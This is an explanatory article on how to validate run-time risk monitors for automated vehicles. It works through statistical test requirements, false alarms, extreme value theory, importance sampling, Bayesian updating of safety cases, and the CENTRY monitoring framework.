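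When developers add up predictions, they must use ones that cover separate periods. If a monitor reports the risk over the next five seconds, and does so ten times a second, its reports cover each moment 50 times, so developers should count only one report in 50.

### How much driving a test needs

If injuries happen at a constant rate R, the chance of none in T hours is exp(−RT). The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

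R = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

To confirm a rate below 10⁻⁷ an hour, a fleet must operate for about 30 million hours without an injury. At 20 mph, that is 600 million miles, more than twice the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. One injury would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

Even a good fleet can fail this test. With a true rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, a fleet would average three injuries in 30 million hours and have only a 5% chance of none. At a tenth of that rate, it would still have a 26% chance of at least one injury.

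A run-time estimate needs evidence for each situation as well as for the average. The car that spends 1% of its time in a bad state has an estimated rate of 10⁻⁵ serious injuries an hour in that state. Confirming that the rate is no higher takes 300,000 hours in that state without a serious injury, which again means 30 million hours of driving.

### Why most alarms can be false

Dangerous moments are more common than injuries, so developers can test an alarm for danger sooner than they can test an estimated probability of injury. But danger is still rare enough that false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a car meets one dangerous second in 1,000 hours, or 3.6 million seconds. Its monitor detects 99% of dangerous seconds and raises a false alarm in one safe second out of 10,000. Over 1,000 hours, it raises about 360 false alarms for each real one, or one false alarm every 2.8 hours.

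The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of danger from one in 3.6 million to about one in 365. Whether the car should act on it depends on how much harm the response might do. Suppose half of all dangerous seconds would lead to an injury unless the car braked hard, and braking hard always prevented the injury. Braking hard at every alarm would then prevent one injury per 730 alarms. This would be well worth doing on a quiet street if hard braking hurt someone there once in 10,000 times, but it would do more harm than good on a crowded motorway if it hurt someone there once in 500 times. Slowing down gently might be sensible in both places.

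Waiting for the alarm to last two seconds would cut false alarms to one in 100 million only if they were independent. They usually aren't, because a shadow that looks like a pedestrian now will probably still look like one a second later. At 30 km/h, the car would also travel another 8 metres while it waited.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory, which deals with the highest values in a set of measurements, can estimate how often crashes happen from the much larger number of near misses. Under mild conditions, the amounts by which measurements exceed a high threshold roughly follow a known family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the ordinary values look like.

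Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, apply the theory to time to collision. They take the lowest value in each encounter between two vehicles and keep the encounters below a threshold of c seconds. They then fit a curve and extend it to zero, where the vehicles touch:

P(crash | time to collision below c) = (1 + ξc ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

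The scale σ and the shape ξ come from the fit. At one junction, c was 0.8 seconds, σ was 0.21 and ξ was −0.15, which gives about one crash in 280 such encounters. This estimate depends heavily on ξ. With the same c and σ, it would be one in 120 if ξ were −0.10 and one in 1,300 if ξ were −0.20. Below about −0.26, the formula gives a crash probability of zero. Liu and colleagues fitted five simulated hours at this junction separately, and ξ ranged from −0.26 to −0.14.

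Researchers simulated five junctions in Leeds using a model of driver behaviour learned from recorded traffic, and compared the predicted crash rates with three years of police records. When they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% range for the true crash rate. When they pooled the hours before fitting, three of the five did.

That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the junctions had between one and eight recorded crashes each, so the ranges were very wide. Guessing 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five. That guess would have been off by an average of 0.65 crashes a year, compared with 0.61 for the better-scoring method. The test therefore can't show whether the method distinguishes dangerous junctions from safe ones.

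The printed formula for annual crashes also omits the number of serious encounters in each observation period. It multiplies the crash probability of one serious encounter only by the number of periods in a year. The published settings suggest that the predictions omit the number of encounters too. If so, including it would raise the predictions many times over.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) presents a method for deciding which situations an automated car should be ready for, and this method does include how often events occur. It multiplies the number of events per hour by the share above the threshold and by the probability from the fitted curve. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes 20.6 times an hour, as in the recorded driving described earlier. If one braking event in 100 is harder than a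 threshold of 4 m/s², and the excess over that threshold follows an exponential curve with a mean of 0.5 m/s², the car should expect braking harder than 9 m/s² about once in 100,000 hours.

Extrapolating from near misses to crashes assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same process. This is plausible for drivers who brake a little too late, but much less plausible for a car whose sensors miss a pedestrian completely, because that car doesn't brake at all. Thousands of near misses in which the car did detect the pedestrian are little help in estimating how often it fails to.

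Measurement errors can also distort the result. In *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, Salah, Li and Wang (2026) warn that a perception system can do well on standard detection tests and still produce tracks too unstable for identifying near misses. For example, it may confuse two vehicles when one passes behind the other. Extreme value theory uses only the most extreme measurements, so a few such errors could dominate the fit. Salah and colleagues also report that other researchers have used the theory to estimate short-term crash risk from the movements automated vehicles record around them, which is closer to what a run-time monitor needs than a junction's yearly total.

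### Simulating rare cases more often

Engineers can also test run-time estimates against simulated crashes. Importance sampling, the method behind the earlier estimates for adaptive cruise control, simulates dangerous cases more often than they occur and then gives each one less weight. De Gelder and Op den Camp use it to estimate how often a skilled, attentive driver would avoid a collision.

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one encounter out of 10,000, and a tenth of those encounters end in a collision. The overall collision probability is 10⁻⁵, so engineers would need ten million random simulations to see about 100 collisions. If they make half of the simulations hard-braking cases, they need only 2,000. Each collision gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 2,000 = 10⁻⁵.

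The method assumes that engineers know how often the dangerous case occurs and that the simulation is realistic once that case begins. If they assume that very hard braking happens in one encounter out of 10,000 but it happens in one out of 1,000, the estimate will be ten times too low, however many simulations they run. The usual margin of error covers only random sampling error.

Crashes matter most for estimating risk, but they are hard to simulate realistically. Liu and colleagues also counted the crashes in their simulations directly. Three junctions had none in five simulated hours. The fourth had one, equivalent to 1,752 a year, and the fifth had 27, or 47,304 a year. The police had recorded fewer than three a year at either of these two. The driver model was trained on many near misses but few or no crashes, so it had little basis for reproducing how people crash.

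Engineers could test a run-time monitor by replaying the weighted cases with it switched on. They would learn fairly quickly whether it gives high estimates before simulated collisions, but they would still need ordinary driving to measure its false alarms.

### Updating the safety case

A fleet's safety case contains a risk estimate before the fleet goes into service. Bayesian updating treats that estimate as if it were earlier data and adds the new data to it. Suppose the estimate is 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour, and developers give it the same weight as a record of one injury in ten million hours. If the fleet then has one serious injury in its first million hours, the updated rate is 2 ÷ 11 million, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

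If they had treated the original figure as if it came from only 0.1 injuries in one million hours, the same injury would have raised the estimated rate to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The fleet's record alone would give 10⁻⁶. The estimate therefore depends on how much weight the earlier evidence deserves, and when harm is rare, this judgement can affect the estimate more than years of driving data.

Failure estimates for individual safeguards can be updated faster than injury estimates, because safeguards fail more often than people get hurt. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance suggest using operational data to refine the initial expert-assigned probabilities in their Bayesian network. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) goes further by connecting such data to an approved level of risk.

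Denney and Pai want to detect "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safeguards to improve performance. Nothing goes wrong, so the system seems safe, but its risk has risen above the approved level. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. The harm to avoid is running off the side, and a bow-tie diagram links it to threats and barriers. The method has five steps:

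1. Approve a baseline. The probabilities in the diagram give a 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ chance of running off a wet runway at dusk in low visibility.
2. Choose indicators, each with a quantity to measure, a threshold and a period or number of operations. One barrier switches off the neural network when it becomes unreliable. It worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, and its indicator permits at most two failures in ten taxi operations.
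3. Update the probabilities. Operators start switching the network off later, and the barrier fails four times in ten operations. Its estimated success rate falls from 75% to (24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10), or 71%. The estimated chance of obscured runway markings, a threat that calls for this barrier, rises from 5% to 6.7%.
4. Recalculate the risk. It is now 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.49 times the baseline.
5. Revise the system or the safety argument where the indicators no longer support its claims.

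Operators must keep counting failures by the original definition. If they relaxed the definition along with the safeguard, the record would not show the change. The exact risk ratio also matters, because a 49% increase leaves the aircraft in the same broad risk category. In the example, operators then relax the emergency braking as well, which raises the risk to 15 times the baseline and above the permitted level. The method can detect this increase before any aircraft leaves the runway.

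In the example, a barrier that still worked 75% of the time would breach its indicator's threshold in 47% of ten-operation periods, so the indicator is a poor test of whether anything has changed. The update also counts six of the ten operations both as successes for the barrier and as operations in which the markings were not obscured and the barrier was not needed, but these are incompatible. The risk ratio would be about 1.7 if the barrier was needed only four times and about 2.1 if it was needed all ten times.

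Denney and Pai describe the examples as illustrative, and their tool so far carries forward only the average of each probability, not its uncertainty. They suggest that for rare events, the ratio of a probability to a baseline may be more credible than the probability itself. This is reasonable, since an error that changes both figures by the same factor cancels out, but the baseline could be unsafe even if the ratio is correct.

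They also separate this updating, which happens between missions, from risk assessment during a mission. After each month of service, developers could combine the two by putting the revised barrier probabilities into a run-time model like the one Hartsell and colleagues tested in simulation. The car would then use those probabilities in its next estimates.

### Fast updates to confidence

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update confidence in a claim much more often. Its example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. The method divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 100%. A monitor checks ten camera frames at a time and counts a frame as a failure if the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones.

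Ten good frames give 10 ÷ 12, or 83%, belief and leave 17% uncertainty. If two of the ten are bad, belief falls to 67%, disbelief is 17% and uncertainty stays at 17%. The method adds this evidence to the existing confidence in the detector, then moves some belief to disbelief as a penalty for the failures. Ordinary Bayesian updating has no such penalty, so a mostly good set of frames could raise confidence despite the failures.

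The penalty suits a warning system, because an engineer would want to know about a sudden run of missed cones. But it also means that a 90% belief may not match a 90% success rate, so developers can't use the result directly to calculate injuries per hour.

Herd and colleagues assume that each set of frames is independent of the last, although successive sets may show the same cones in the same light. A minute beside one set of roadworks could therefore be counted as far more evidence than it is. They tested the method in a simulator, where the position of every cone was known. On the road, developers would need another way to identify the cones a car missed, such as having people label the recordings later.

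### CENTRY and the risk behind an acceptable rating

Banerjee and Raju (2026) address the problem that a controller can act only on a monitor's risk rating, which may differ from the true risk. Their framework, *CENTRY*, monitors AI systems in service by observing their inputs and actions, without access to their inner workings. It uses unexpected behaviour to infer the hidden risks arising from the training data, the hardware and the model, and rates each from 0 to 1. If a rating exceeds its threshold, the framework can restrict the system, for example by switching to a safer model.

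One of its theorems applies to almost any monitor:

P(true risk above its limit) ≤ η + α

Here η bounds the probability that the true risk exceeds its limit while the rating is acceptable, and α bounds the probability that the rating is above its threshold. Whenever the true risk exceeds its limit, the rating is either acceptable or above its threshold, so the probability that the true risk exceeds its limit is at most η + α. For example, if η is 0.1% and α is 0.4%, that probability is at most 0.5%.

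The theorem assumes η and does not show how to achieve it. A monitor that rates everything as acceptable has an α of zero, but its η is the probability that the true risk is too high. Using the theorem therefore requires measuring η, which is difficult because the true risk is an expected harm, not an observable event. Neither an injury nor an uneventful hour proves whether the risk was above or below its limit.

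Banerjee and Raju suggest changing one component at a time, such as by installing a less robust model, and checking whether the corresponding rating rises. Suppose developers run 1,000 such trials in which they know the risk is too high, and the rating stays acceptable in 20, a miss rate of 2%. To calculate η, they must multiply this miss rate by how often the risk is too high in service, which is the quantity the theorem is supposed to bound.

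A more direct way would be to pick moments at random from ordinary operation and estimate the true risk at each, perhaps by simulating thousands of ways operation could have continued from there. If 3,000 such moments included none that the monitor rated acceptable despite excessive risk, the 95% upper limit on η would be about 0.1%, assuming the simulations were accurate.

Limiting the risk over a longer period takes much more evidence. Suppose developers want at most a 1% chance that any of the three risks exceeds its limit during an hour, divided into 360 ten-second steps. Splitting the 1% equally leaves about 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ for each risk at each step. Even if α were zero, confirming an η that small would take about 324,000 independent moments with no dangerous miss.

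The bound must also hold given the information available to the monitor at the time, so a low average η is not enough. If η is 5% in fog and fog makes up 1% of operation, fog adds only 0.05 percentage points to the average. Developers would have to measure η separately in fog and in every other condition that matters.

CENTRY also has a theorem that uses predicted probabilities instead of ratings. The theorem allows the monitor to overestimate the chance of excessive risk, but limits how far the monitor may underestimate it. For example, if developers permit a 1% chance and the estimates may be up to 0.3 percentage points too low, the system must keep the estimated chance at or below 0.7%. Developers therefore need a reliable figure for how far the monitor may underestimate the chance.

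Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested the framework in experiments. They acknowledge that it omits risks from the people and surroundings a system interacts with, and suggest adding components for these. For the car beside the van, most of the danger comes from the street, so such a component would be essential.

### When the car prevents the harm

If a monitor works well, the car will act on its estimates and prevent many of the outcomes that could have tested them. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions the monitor reports a 1% chance of injury if the car doesn't brake. The car brakes each time, and nobody is hurt. The injury record would be the same whether the braking prevented ten injuries or all 1,000 alarms were false.

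Developers could run the monitor silently while people drive, but the outcomes would reflect how people respond to danger, which may differ from how the car would behave. Deliberately ignoring some alarms would test the estimates more directly, but it would be indefensible where an alarm might correctly indicate danger to a child.

A better approach is to check the parts of the estimate that braking doesn't change. Once the car has passed the van, its cameras can usually see whether anyone was standing behind the van. If the monitor estimated a one-in-10,000 chance that someone was there on each of a million passes, the cameras should have seen someone on about 100 of them. The car can count these cases even if it slowed down every time and nobody stepped out. Developers would still have to estimate how often such people step into the road and how badly a collision would hurt them, but they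 could test one of the most uncertain numbers without waiting for an injury.

### Hazards outside the model

A monitor can be perfectly calibrated for every hazard it includes and still underestimate the total risk, because its estimate excludes all other hazards. For example, a monitor that covers hidden pedestrians, braking vehicles and faulty sensors, but not doors opening from parked cars, might report too low a risk on a street full of parked cars.

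Operators of a large fleet might eventually notice the difference. If the fleet's monitors predicted 19 injuries and 40 happened, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and investigators could look for what the unexpected injuries had in common. If severe injuries occurred at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, though, it might take years to accumulate enough cases to reveal a pattern.

Doubling every estimate would correct the average, but the car would slow down too much for hidden pedestrians and still pass too close to the doors.
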